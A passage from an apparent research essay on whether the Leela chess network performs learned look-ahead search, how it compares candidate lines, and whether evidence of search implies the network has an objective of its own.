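Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that the network often guessed the first move without working out why that move wins. The 2024 study had reduced this risk by removing puzzles whose first move a weaker network could find. Jenner agreed, though, that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

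### Whether Leela compares different lines

In the same interview, Jenner described an unpublished trial on a few positions in which either of two moves led to checkmate. The network still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers disrupted one of the moves inside it, but not when they disrupted both. Jenner thought this resembled a maximum or a logical "or".

Suppose there are two lines, each worth 0.9 normally and 0.2 when disrupted. A network that takes the maximum would give 0.9 after one disruption and 0.2 after two. One that averages the lines would already fall to 0.55 after the first. The trial fits the maximum better, but the team never found a good way to repeat it on many puzzles.

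Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested something similar with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave the first moves of two different lines a probability of at least 30% each. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that a move's probability depends partly on what could follow it. Fifth moves also affected Leela's choice, and seventh moves did so weakly, but Cruz couldn't determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

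The network could produce these results without comparing the lines before its last layer. Softmax probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's logit raises the probability of the others. In puzzles where both lines fit the usual pattern, Cruz found that the main look-ahead head carried information back within each line separately, with no sign of attention between them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also reports that the computations for different moves in a newer Leela network run largely in parallel.

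If this is how Leela works, the comparison happens in the final softmax or argmax, as it does in an image classifier. The two differ in how they compute the logits. Leela's logit for a move can depend on a position two or more moves later, while the logit for "cat" depends only on the photograph. On this account, a classifier's last layer can be the selection step of a real search, but having such a layer isn't evidence that a network searches.

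Scoring moves this way can still produce mistakes. In one position from the newer study, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence.

### From search to an objective

The 2019 definition was meant to support the inference that a model that searches has an objective of its own. If every classifier counts as search, this inference fails, unless one is willing to say that a cat-or-dog network has an objective in the same worrying sense. Measuring search on a scale could preserve a weaker inference, that more search makes an objective more likely, but a high score wouldn't reveal what the objective is. Finding the step where the network evaluates options would reveal a criterion, though perhaps one that it uses only at that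 stage. Research on look-ahead mostly doesn't address the inference. Jenner suggested that Leela could search without explicitly representing the aim of winning anywhere.

The inference also assumes that the model acts on its criterion. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes 8,648 puzzles in which Leela does not. In these "forgotten puzzles", the right move ranks first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead appears to work normally.

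In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value head also rates the position after the right move above the position after the policy head's choice. The training objective doesn't explain the mistake either. When the researchers ran the tree search that supplies Leela's training targets, an average of 93% of its visits went to the right move.

The final layers seem to override the solution because they favour safe play. Most forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted its activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. In these positions, Leela does not play the move it rates most likely to win, though someone who had found only the look-ahead and the value head might reasonably have concluded that it always does.

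Evidence of search would therefore have to come with separate evidence about the objective. One test that bears on both, proposed by Leela's critic, is to retrain the network on *helpmates*, problems in which the two players cooperate to reach checkmate. A general procedure for looking ahead should adapt quickly to the new goal, while patterns for beating an opponent would help little. Jenner expected the retrained network to learn faster than a new one, but mainly because of skills closer to pattern recognition, so even fast learning would not be conclusive.
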